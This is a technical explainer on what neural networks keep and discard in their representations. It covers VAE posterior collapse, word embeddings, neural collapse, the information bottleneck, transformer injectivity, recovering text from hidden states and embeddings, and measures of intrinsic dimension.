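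If the data has variances 9 and 1 along its two axes and the noise variance is fixed at 2, the model uses only one latent. The model's variance along each axis is w² + 2, where w is the decoder's weight for that axis's latent. Matching a variance of 9 requires w² = 7. Matching a variance of 1 would require w² = −1, which is impossible, so the best fit is w = 0. The decoder then ignores that latent, so the encoder can lower the loss by making its distribution for that latent identical to p(z).

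The surviving latent isn't an exact copy of the coordinate either. At the optimum, the encoder maps a coordinate x to a distribution with mean √7 x/9 and variance 2/9. The decoder multiplies by √7, so its average output is 7x/9, or about 2.33 when x = 3. PCA would return exactly 3. The latent carries ½ log₂(9/2), or roughly 1.1 bits, about each data point.

If the eigenvalues are distinct, the linear VAE's decoder columns at the optimum are the scaled principal components themselves, not just vectors that span the same subspace. This is because the encoder's noise is independent across latent coordinates, and a rotated code wouldn't fit that restriction.

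Researchers have often blamed the KL term for posterior collapse, the switching off of latents. Lucas and colleagues disagree, at least for the linear case. They proved that the linear VAE's loss adds no bad local optima to those already present when we fit probabilistic PCA by maximising the probability of the data directly. If training also adjusts the noise variance, its best value is the average variance of the directions left out. This average can't exceed the variance of any direction kept, so in ordinary cases every available latent stays on.

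The theory is less reliable for deep VAEs. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and others with 500 latents on photographs of faces (CelebA). They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL term stayed below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs. The table gives the share of collapsed latents, averaged over five runs:

| Noise variance, fixed or at the start | Digits, noise fixed | Digits, noise learned | Faces, noise fixed | Faces, noise learned |
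|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 3% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

In deep VAEs trained on digits with fixed noise, collapse follows the linear theory well. On faces, the share of collapsed latents rises from 3% to 33% as the noise falls from 1 to 0.1, which the theory doesn't predict. When the noise was learned on the digits, it always ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed latents still ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the noise's initial value. This suggests that deep VAEs get stuck in local optima.

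With a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder, the best solution is still that of probabilistic PCA, but the guarantees about the axes and local optima no longer hold in general. If the decoder is nonlinear, the model no longer corresponds to probabilistic PCA either.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, propose an approximate rule for deep VAEs: all the latents collapse once the decoder's noise exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. In their test on artificial data, the largest eigenvalue was 1, and the KL term fell to zero when the noise reached 1. This was a mild test because the data were Gaussian and a linear model can describe them completely. They also report agreement on real images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with predicted thresholds of about 22 and 24. The rule is based on whether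 the collapsed solution is stable under small changes, which doesn't rule out a better solution further away. It also covers only total collapse, so it doesn't predict which latents survive at lower noise.

### Word embeddings

Unlike a language model's embedding lookup, older word embeddings do perform a compression, but what they compress is a table of statistics about words.

The best-known method is word2vec, which learns two vectors for each word, w for the word itself and c for its role as context. Training collects pairs of words that occur within a few positions of each other in a large text. For each real pair, it creates k fake ones by keeping the word and replacing the context with a random word. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)), so training raises the dot product for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones.

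Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, calculated where the two pressures balance. If every dot product could take its best value independently of the others, the result would be

w · c = ln( P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ) − ln k

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. It compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent.

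Suppose a text yields a million word-context pairs. "River" is the word in 1,000 of them, "bank" is the context in 2,000, and the two appear together in 40. Chance would produce 2 such pairs, so the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 20 and the PMI is ln 20, about 3.0. With k = 5, training also produces about 10 fake pairs of "river" and "bank". The best dot product is then ln(40/10), about 1.39, which gives an estimated probability of 0.8 that a pair is real, equal to the share of real pairs among the 50.

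Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from Wikipedia, so the table of all these values has almost 36 billion cells. If each vector has 500 numbers, the dot products form a matrix of rank at most 500, so they can only approximate the table. This is the same kind of dimensionality reduction as PCA. Each word still has its own vector, but 500 numbers replace its row of 189,533 association values.

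Word2vec's loss counts errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones, so its approximation differs from the one that PCA's squared error would choose. Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec with a singular value decomposition, which counts errors in every cell equally, of a simplified version of the table. The decomposition did at least as well at judging word similarity, but word2vec was better at analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They suspected the weighting explains the difference.

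Pairs that never occur cause a further problem, because their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, point out that the vectors in practice never have enough dimensions to reproduce the PMI table, and that nobody had established which approximation word2vec learns. They solved a slightly different problem exactly. They replaced word2vec's loss with a polynomial that closely matches it when the dot products are small, gave each word a single vector, and chose weights that reduce the influence of common pairs. The loss then becomes, up to constants, the squared difference between the dot products and a matrix with entries

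M(i, j) = ( P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) ) / ( ½ ( P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) ) )

These entries lie between −2 and 2. "River" and "bank" get 19/10.5, about 1.81, and a pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity. The Eckart–Young theorem now applies, and the best d-dimensional embedding consists of the d leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. As with the linear autoencoder, the solution is unique only up to a rotation.

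Karkada and colleagues could also describe training from start to finish. When the vectors start small, the model learns one direction at a time, beginning with the largest eigenvalue, and a direction with half the eigenvalue takes roughly twice as long to learn. Stopping early therefore leaves out the weaker directions. Trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model learned features much like those of word2vec and performed similarly on standard tests. Its leading directions corresponded to broad topics. With most other weightings, however, the best low-rank approximation has no known formula.

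Quite subtle relations can survive the compression. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier findings that analogies appear in the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix, and that adding more eigenvectors strengthens them only up to a point. The embeddings still lack any information that was missing from the matrix. Plain co-occurrence counts ignore word order inside the window, and a word with two meanings has only one row, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share a vector.

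The argument extends only partly to language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model that learns vectors for both contexts and next words. Its central matrix records which words can follow which contexts, regardless of how likely each word is. In a real language model, a deep network has to compute the context vectors from the text, so it can't set each one freely.

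### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images. It makes altered copies of each image, called augmentations, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The loss is lower when the network gives two copies of the same image similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones.

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) connects this to dimensionality reduction through a graph whose points are all possible augmented images. An edge joins two images if they can come from the same original. The paper shows that, for a particular contrastive loss, the best network performs a spectral decomposition of this graph, so its vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of edge strengths. As with the word embeddings, the dot products approximate a large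 table, but here the choice of augmentations determines the entries.

A tiny example has a photograph of a mug and a photograph of a tree, and an augmentation that removes the colour half the time. There are four augmented images: mug in colour, mug in grey, tree in colour and tree in grey. After normalisation, the matrix of edges is

| | Mug, colour | Mug, grey | Tree, colour | Tree, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
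| Mug, colour | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Mug, grey | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, colour | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Tree, grey | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Two eigenvectors have eigenvalue 1 and together separate mugs from trees. The other two separate colour from grey and have eigenvalue 0, so they contribute nothing to the matrix. The augmentation makes the best network discard colour, so it gives both pictures of the mug the same vector, whether its latent space has four dimensions or four thousand.

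Real augmentations usually link images less completely, so the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and the network may keep some of the information that the augmentation changes. Whether losing this information is harmful depends on the later task. Ignoring colour helps a network recognise mugs but makes it harder to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

HaoChen and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can classify images accurately from these vectors if images of the same class are well connected in the graph. These results apply to networks that minimise the loss well, including deep nonlinear ones, so they are more general than the linear autoencoder's theorem. They don't guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum, and other contrastive losses need their own analysis.

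### Classifiers

A classifier's loss measures only how well it predicts the right class. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that when training continues long after the network has classified every training example correctly, the activations of each class in the last hidden layer shrink towards a single point, the class average. They named this neural collapse.

The class averages also spread out as evenly as possible. Their vectors from the common centre approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of K classes. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The K vectors sum to zero, so they span only K − 1 dimensions. A network that recognises ten digits would use nine dimensions of its last hidden layer, even if that layer had 512 units.

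In the limit, the layer discards every difference between two training images of the same class, such as the slant of a handwritten 7. PCA on the pixels would probably keep the slant, because it changes many pixels at once, but keeping it does not help reduce the classifier's loss.

Neural collapse is a tendency of the last layer's activations on the training data. Earlier layers can still carry the slant, and new images form looser clusters than the training images do. The clusters shrink without reaching zero size, so a sensitive probe may still recover differences within a class. Proofs of collapse often treat the last-layer activations as free parameters, so they don't show that a given deep network can produce them.

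Language models don't meet the conditions. Spacing a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens evenly would require 127,999 dimensions, but the residual stream of a small Llama 3 has 4,096. The same text can also continue in several ways, so no model can predict every next token in its training data correctly.

### The autoencoders inside image generators

Many image generators work in the latent space of an autoencoder, because generating a short code takes less computation than generating every pixel. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, established this approach. Its encoder turns a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, into a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. This is a reduction by a factor of 48. The generator produces a new grid, and the decoder turns it into a picture.

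Squared error alone would give blurred pictures, because if the code doesn't specify where each hair lies, the decoder gets the lowest average error by averaging over all the possibilities. Training such autoencoders therefore usually involves two more loss terms. One compares the activations that the original and rebuilt pictures produce in an image-recognition network. The other comes from a separate network that learns to distinguish rebuilt pictures from real ones. With these terms, the decoder can fill in plausible hair, though the individual strands differ from the original. The code keeps the layout, shapes and colours but loses exact fine detail, and the loss is most noticeable in small lettering and distant faces.

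A larger code preserves more detail but reduces the number of coordinates less. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, uses 16 numbers per position instead of four, which lowers the reduction factor to 12. Some newer designs take the code from a network that already recognises images and train only the decoder. Such a code can be as large as the picture, and then the autoencoder reorganises the picture without reducing the number of coordinates.

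### What each objective keeps and loses

| Network | What the loss rewards | What it keeps | What it loses | What fails in deep, nonlinear networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder | Low squared error | The directions with the most variance | Everything outside the PCA subspace | The optimum need not be a flat subspace |
| Linear VAE | Low squared error and a cheap code | Directions with more variance than the decoder's noise, shrunk and blurred | Directions with less variance than the noise | Collapse also depends on where training starts |
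| Word2vec | Telling real word pairs from random ones | The main patterns of co-occurrence | Word order, separate word senses and weaker patterns | Context vectors are no longer free parameters |
| Contrastive network | Similar vectors for altered copies of an image | What the copies share | What the augmentations change | The optimum can still hold, but training may miss it |
| Classifier | The right label | Class membership | Differences within a class, in the last layer | Collapse is a tendency and needs few classes with clear labels |
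| Image generator's autoencoder | A close and realistic rebuilt picture | Layout, shapes and colours | Exact fine detail | No theorem identifies the code |

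## Does a language model discard information about its input?

A language model's final vector almost certainly identifies the whole prompt, if we treat its coordinates as exact real numbers. Actual coordinates have about 16 bits each, and recovering the prompt from them can be very hard. The data-processing inequality allows each layer of a neural network to discard information about the input but doesn't require it to. Classifiers come close to keeping only what the output needs, since differences within a class almost disappear in their last layer.

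### The information bottleneck

The best-known form of the filter idea is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to deep learning in 2015. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T a layer's activation. A good activation, on this account, minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with the cost of a bit about the input. The ideal layer would keep only the information that helps to predict the label.

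Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea in 2017 on small networks whose nonlinearity was tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) reports that they averaged over 50 networks with different random starting weights and data sets. The estimates of both I(X; T) and I(T; Y) rose at first. In a second phase, the estimate of I(X; T), the information about the input, fell until training converged. The training procedure did not explicitly reward this compression, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that it explains why trained networks do well on new data.

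Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU. One likely reason is that researchers estimated the information by sorting each unit's output into bins and treating outputs in the same bin as equal.

Suppose a unit receives the input 1 or 2, multiplies it by a weight of 0.5 and applies tanh. The outputs are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins if the bins are 0.1 wide. If training raises the weight to 3, the outputs become 0.995 and 0.99999, which share a bin, so the estimate drops from one bit to zero. The outputs still differ, so an exact calculation would still give one bit. A ReLU unit with a weight of 3 would output 3 and 6, and the estimate would stay at one bit.

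The argument became heated. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a response to Saxe and colleagues on the peer-review site OpenReview: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Later results were mixed. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the theory, lists several studies that found compression, including one with a ReLU network on handwritten digits and one with larger networks on the ImageNet photographs. A 2020 study of infinitely wide networks, where the information is easier to compute, found no compression.

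Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues identified a more basic problem in 2019. If a network contains no randomness, the mutual information I(X; T) can hardly change. When 1,000 equally likely inputs produce 1,000 different activations, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however close together the activations are. For continuous inputs it is usually infinite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the rise and fall in the original plots can't have been a change in mutual information.

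Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise to the layers, which makes the information finite and sensitive to the distance between activations. These noisy networks did compress, because activations with the same label moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. Networks without noise form the same clusters but lose no information. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) described the compression phase as still under debate, and the hypothesis as verified only in tiny networks and special cases.

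The debate never settled whether compression makes networks generalise, but it did distinguish between a layer moving two activations closer together and making them identical. The filter picture treats these as the same, but in a noiseless network only making activations identical destroys information.

### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

A transformer predicts the next token from its final-layer vector at the last token. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (October 2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that, with probability one over the random starting weights, any two different prompts produce different vectors in a transformer of the usual kind. In other words, the map from prompts to vectors is injective.

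A toy model shows the idea. Suppose the model represents "cat" by a number c and "dog" by a number d, multiplies the first token's number by p and the second's by q, and adds the results. "Cat dog" gives cp + dq and "dog cat" gives dp + cq. The difference is

(c − d)(p − q)

so the two prompts collide only if c equals d or p equals q. If we draw the four numbers at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero. The settings that cause a collision do exist, but like a line drawn on a dartboard, they have no area to hit.

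For a real transformer, the proof relies on the layers being real-analytic functions of the weights, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. A real-analytic function can't be zero throughout a region, however small, unless it is zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts s and s′ and look at the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of all the weights θ:

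h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Embeddings, attention, the rescaling steps and smooth nonlinearities are all real-analytic, and so is any combination of them. So h is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume (a set of measure zero). We can rule out the first case by constructing one setting where h is above zero. If the prompts differ in their last token, we switch off everything except the embeddings. If they differ only earlier, we make one attention head copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the weight settings that make at least one pair collide also form a set with no volume.

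Smoothness matters because a unit that computes ReLU(wx), which is not smooth, outputs zero for both x = 1 and x = 2 whenever w is negative, which is half of all possible weights. The proof covers GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that are common in current language models.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a transformer's weights still have zero probability of being in the collision set after any finite number of gradient descent steps, if the step size is between 0 and 1. Each step changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Some updates of this form collapse a whole region of weights to a point. With the loss ½θ² and a step size of exactly 1, for example, every starting value lands on zero after one step. The proof shows that this can't happen to a transformer on any region with volume when the step size is between 0 and 1. Away from a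 set of measure zero, each step stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening it. The weights therefore stay spread over a continuous range, which keeps the probability of hitting the collision set at zero.

The result is consistent with the fact that parts of a transformer can merge vectors. A rescaling step maps many vectors to the same output, but the model receives only sequences of tokens, which are isolated points. Similarly, the map 2 × upstairs + downstairs has a null space but still gives each setting of the two switches a different number.

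The theorem has two limitations. It holds for a transformer with random weights, before any training, so it isn't evidence of what a model has learned. It also describes an idealised training run, whereas developers routinely clip large gradients and compute updates at low precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth versions of other training methods, but notes that the proof covers neither practice.

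### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They found no collisions, where a collision meant a distance below 0.000001. The smallest distances between any two prompts in four of the models were:

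| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

These distances grow with depth, whereas the filter picture would suggest that they shrink. Much of the growth comes from the vectors getting longer in later layers. Von Strauss divided the distances between nearest neighbours by the average vector length and found that the ratio stayed roughly constant from layer to layer.

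A sample of 100,000 prompts is also not a demanding test, because 17 bits are enough to give each prompt a different label. A second, harder experiment took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each one, which produced more than 343 billion pairs of prompts per model. Many of these pairs differ only in their last token. In both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, the two prompts in every pair still had different vectors.

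### Recovering a prompt token by token

An injective map has an inverse, but finding it may be impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. It relies on each position's vector depending only on the token there and the ones before it.

SIPIT starts at the first position, runs candidate tokens through the model and compares each result with the stored vector. When one matches, that token must be the first token of the prompt. SIPIT then keeps that token, tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas trying every possible 20-token prompt would take about 10⁹⁴. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and in two larger models it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary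 for each token.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. A tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so SIPIT's success didn't depend on the predictability of English.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a different search on the same kind of data. For each position, the method starts from an arbitrary embedding, adjusts it gradually until the model's output matches the stored vector, and then looks for a real token nearby. With up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised the figure to 97.5%. Most of the failures were common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions.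 On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and made no errors.

The vectors contained the same information in both runs, so the increase in recovery from 66.9% to 97.5% came from the search. A low recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has discarded information.

For SIPIT to get its perfect score, each vector has to identify only one token once the earlier tokens are known, which takes about 16 bits. The score therefore doesn't show that the last vector alone contains the whole prompt in recoverable form. With only that vector, SIPIT can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest, because every wrong token changes the result. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final vector to future work. They also argue that any system that stores hidden states is in effect storing the user's text, and their experiments support this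 when the states at every position are stored.

### What finite precision allows

The theorem treats each coordinate as a real number with infinitely many digits, but on a computer, a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds only 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes up to 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are possible vectors. Some of those prompts must therefore share a final vector, whatever the weights are. Current models accept prompts many times longer, so such a model cannot be injective over all its possible inputs.

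Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this limit matters less for ordinary text, which is much more predictable and needs far fewer than 17 bits per token. The count is also only an upper limit, and a model could merge prompts long before reaching it.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's capacity a model can use in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one adjustable vector at the start of a frozen language model's input and optimised the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of a novel or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The novel passage could be longer because the model can predict much of a novel without the vector. The vector contributed about the same amount of information in both cases, between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, or roughly 7%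 of its 65,536-bit capacity.

A long search found each of these input vectors, one text at a time. They show that a vector of this size can hold a long text in a form the model can decode. The vector the model computes when it reads a prompt results from training to predict the next token, and might be much harder to decode.

Rounding can give two different prompts the same vector. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if two prompts are identical except that one repeats the last token, their final vectors move arbitrarily close together as the prompts get longer. For example, suppose a layer averages the values of all tokens, and a prompt has 2,000 ones followed by either one zero or two. The averages are 0.9995 and 0.9990. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both averages round to 1. *Why do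 LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) treats this as part of a wider tendency of transformers to mix tokens together too much, which gets worse with depth and longer prompts.

Rounding cannot make two different vectors in a set identical if it moves each vector by less than half the set's margin, the smallest distance between any two of its vectors. To test the effect of rounding in practice, von Strauss ran models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, then rounded the stored activations. No two activations were identical at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 identical pairs, mainly in its deeper layers.

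Those collisions come from how the vectors are arranged, not from a lack of capacity. Even at 4 bits per number, each vector has 16,384 bits, and 17 would be enough to label all the prompts. The rounding used evenly spaced levels across the range of a layer's activations, so a few extreme coordinates could make the steps very coarse. If the largest coordinate is 150, for example, the 4-bit steps are 20 apart, and every coordinate between −10 and 10 becomes zero. Using a separate scale for each coordinate would probably cause fewer collisions.

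This differs from the low-precision test that Nikolaou and colleagues ran, in which they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. That gave them a slightly different model, but its activations still had finer precision than 4 bits. Rounding the activations removes digits from the vectors themselves.

### Recovering text from a single vector

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover text from the last token's vector alone. A small trained network converts the vector into a few artificial token embeddings, and a second language model reconstructs the text from them. This method recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. Performance collapsed when the researchers paired each vector with an unrelated text during training, so the second model wasn't just guessing typical Wikipedia sentences.

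For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for matching words fell from about 0.60 on 8-token passages to 0.36 on 64-token ones. The reconstructions preserved the general topic much better than the wording. In one reconstruction, a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th, and 18 films became 14.

The vector may still hold the missing details in a form that the adapter didn't learn to read, even though it seems to keep only the gist. Sixteen tokens amount to only about 270 bits, a tiny part of what the vector can hold. The same paper also adapts an older method, Vec2Text, to these vectors. On short clinical summaries, which were unlike anything in the training data, Vec2Text recovered about half as much of the wording as the paper's own method. Both methods used vectors from the same models, so the score depends on the decoder as well as the vector.

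*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which was originally designed to recover text from its embedding. A text embedding is a single vector that search engines and chatbots use to find passages about a given subject. Vec2Text makes a first guess at the text, computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the target. A second network then receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025). In its strongest setting, repeated correction recovered the exact wording of 92% of 32-token texts, not just their subject.

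*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. From an OpenAI model's embeddings, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the start or end. The figures for an older open model were 11.1% and 14.8%. These rates are much lower than 92%, but the texts and settings were different and the attack made at most five corrections, so the gap is weak evidence on whether newer embeddings are safer. When the recovered text wasn't exact, it was usually still close in meaning to the original.

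Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two. ALGEN learns a linear map from the target model's embedding space to the attacker's own. Zero2Text needs no training in advance. It has a language model propose sentences and compares their embeddings with the target embedding.

### Present information and usable information

Ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish between a vector that contains a text and one from which a reader can recover it. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by limiting the reader to kinds of predictor chosen in advance.

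Let V be the permitted family of predictors, such as all linear probes. To measure the usable information that an activation H gives about a property Y, we find the member of V that predicts Y best from H and record its average loss in bits, H_V(Y | H). We then find the best predictor in V that ignores the activation and record its loss, H_V(Y). The usable information is the improvement:

I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | H)

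If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals the ordinary mutual information. For a narrower family, the quantity can be much smaller, and later layers can increase it.

The staircase lamp shows both effects. The switch positions carry one bit about the lamp, but the best linear probe can only predict a 50% chance every time, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero. After the two-row layer with ReLU, the usable information is one bit.

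If a definition depends on the probe, we need to know how much of the result comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "river" always 3. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

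Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and scores 92% on the control task, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The first probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 5 points compared with 26 for the second, which means much of its accuracy could come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on the second layer, but substantially less selective.

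Injectivity makes such controls more important. If the final vector identifies the whole prompt, then it contains every property that follows from the prompt, including arbitrary ones such as the number of vowels. A flexible enough probe with enough training data could recover any of these, even from a transformer with random weights. Nikolaou and colleagues are right that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, at least while rounding leaves the vectors distinct. But injectivity also means that the success of a very powerful probe is only weak evidence about how the model organises that information.

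We can show that information is present with evidence that different inputs keep different vectors at the precision the model uses. Showing that it is accessible requires specifying the type of probe used to read it, measuring what the probe recovers from new examples, and checking how much it could have learned without relying on how the model organises the information. Training does seem to make many features accessible to linear probes, and injectivity (different inputs getting different vectors) can't explain why.

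A model's output can also contain information about its input that is hard to recover. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result from the final vector to the probabilities that the model computes from it. The researchers gave a model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. In theory, given enough of these sequences, the hidden instruction fits them better than any other instruction does. Seven standard prompt-search methods, tried 20 times each, never produced a prompt that named the animal, while the researchers' own method did so in 18 of 20 attempts.

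## How many dimensions does a hidden representation use?

The answer depends on which kind of dimension we count. Several studies have reported that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises in a network's early layers and falls in the later ones. But ordinary layers cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension, so the estimates probably reflect how evenly the variance is spread across directions.

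### Three counts

The designer chooses the ambient dimension, and it stays the same however little of the space the activations occupy.

Effective rank measures how many linear directions share the variance. It depends on the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. One version is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

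*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) calls this ratio the effective dimension. The ratio is d when d directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance. For the earlier cloud with variances 9 and 1, it is 10²/(81 + 1), or about 1.22.

A second version uses entropy. We divide each eigenvalue by their total to get shares p₁, p₂, … and compute

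S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Raising e to the power S converts the entropy into a number of directions. For example, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give S = 0.325 and e^S = 1.38. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compare layers using S itself. They note that the original definition of effective rank applies the same formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Using singular values gives 1.75 for our cloud.

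The versions differ far more when the variance has a long tail. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and a hundred others have variance 1 each. The participation ratio is 4.0, e^S is 20, and keeping 99% of the variance takes 99 principal components. Squaring the eigenvalues makes the participation ratio depend heavily on the largest ones. A few coordinates dominate the variance in many language models, so a low ratio there doesn't mean the other directions are unused.

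To define intrinsic dimension exactly, we draw a ball of radius r around a point and ask what share of the data falls inside. On a curve, halving a small radius halves the share. On a surface it leaves a quarter, and in d dimensions it leaves 1/2^d. The share is therefore proportional to r^d, and

d = the limit of ln(share within r) / ln r as r shrinks to zero

This is the pointwise dimension, the definition behind the most common estimators. The three counts differ even on simple shapes:

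| Set of points | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in a plane | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat disc | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Thin ribbon with variances 1 and 0.0001 | 2 | 1.0002 | 2 |
| Closed curve with ten frequencies | 20 | 20 | 1 |

A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 because one angle identifies each point, but it needs two linear dimensions because no straight line contains it. The curve in the last row, (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 10t, sin 10t), also has intrinsic dimension 1, but its 20 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so its effective rank is much higher. The ribbon's effective rank is lower than its intrinsic dimension because it varies very little along its second dimension.

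Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* that intrinsic dimension is hard to measure from samples. They treat the number of principal components that hold 95% of the variance as a reasonable proxy. For the ten-frequency curve, that proxy would give 19, although the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1.

### Why a network adds linear directions

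The staircase lamp is dark exactly when its two switches differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). No linear probe can therefore classify the lamp as lit or dark from the positions of the two switches.

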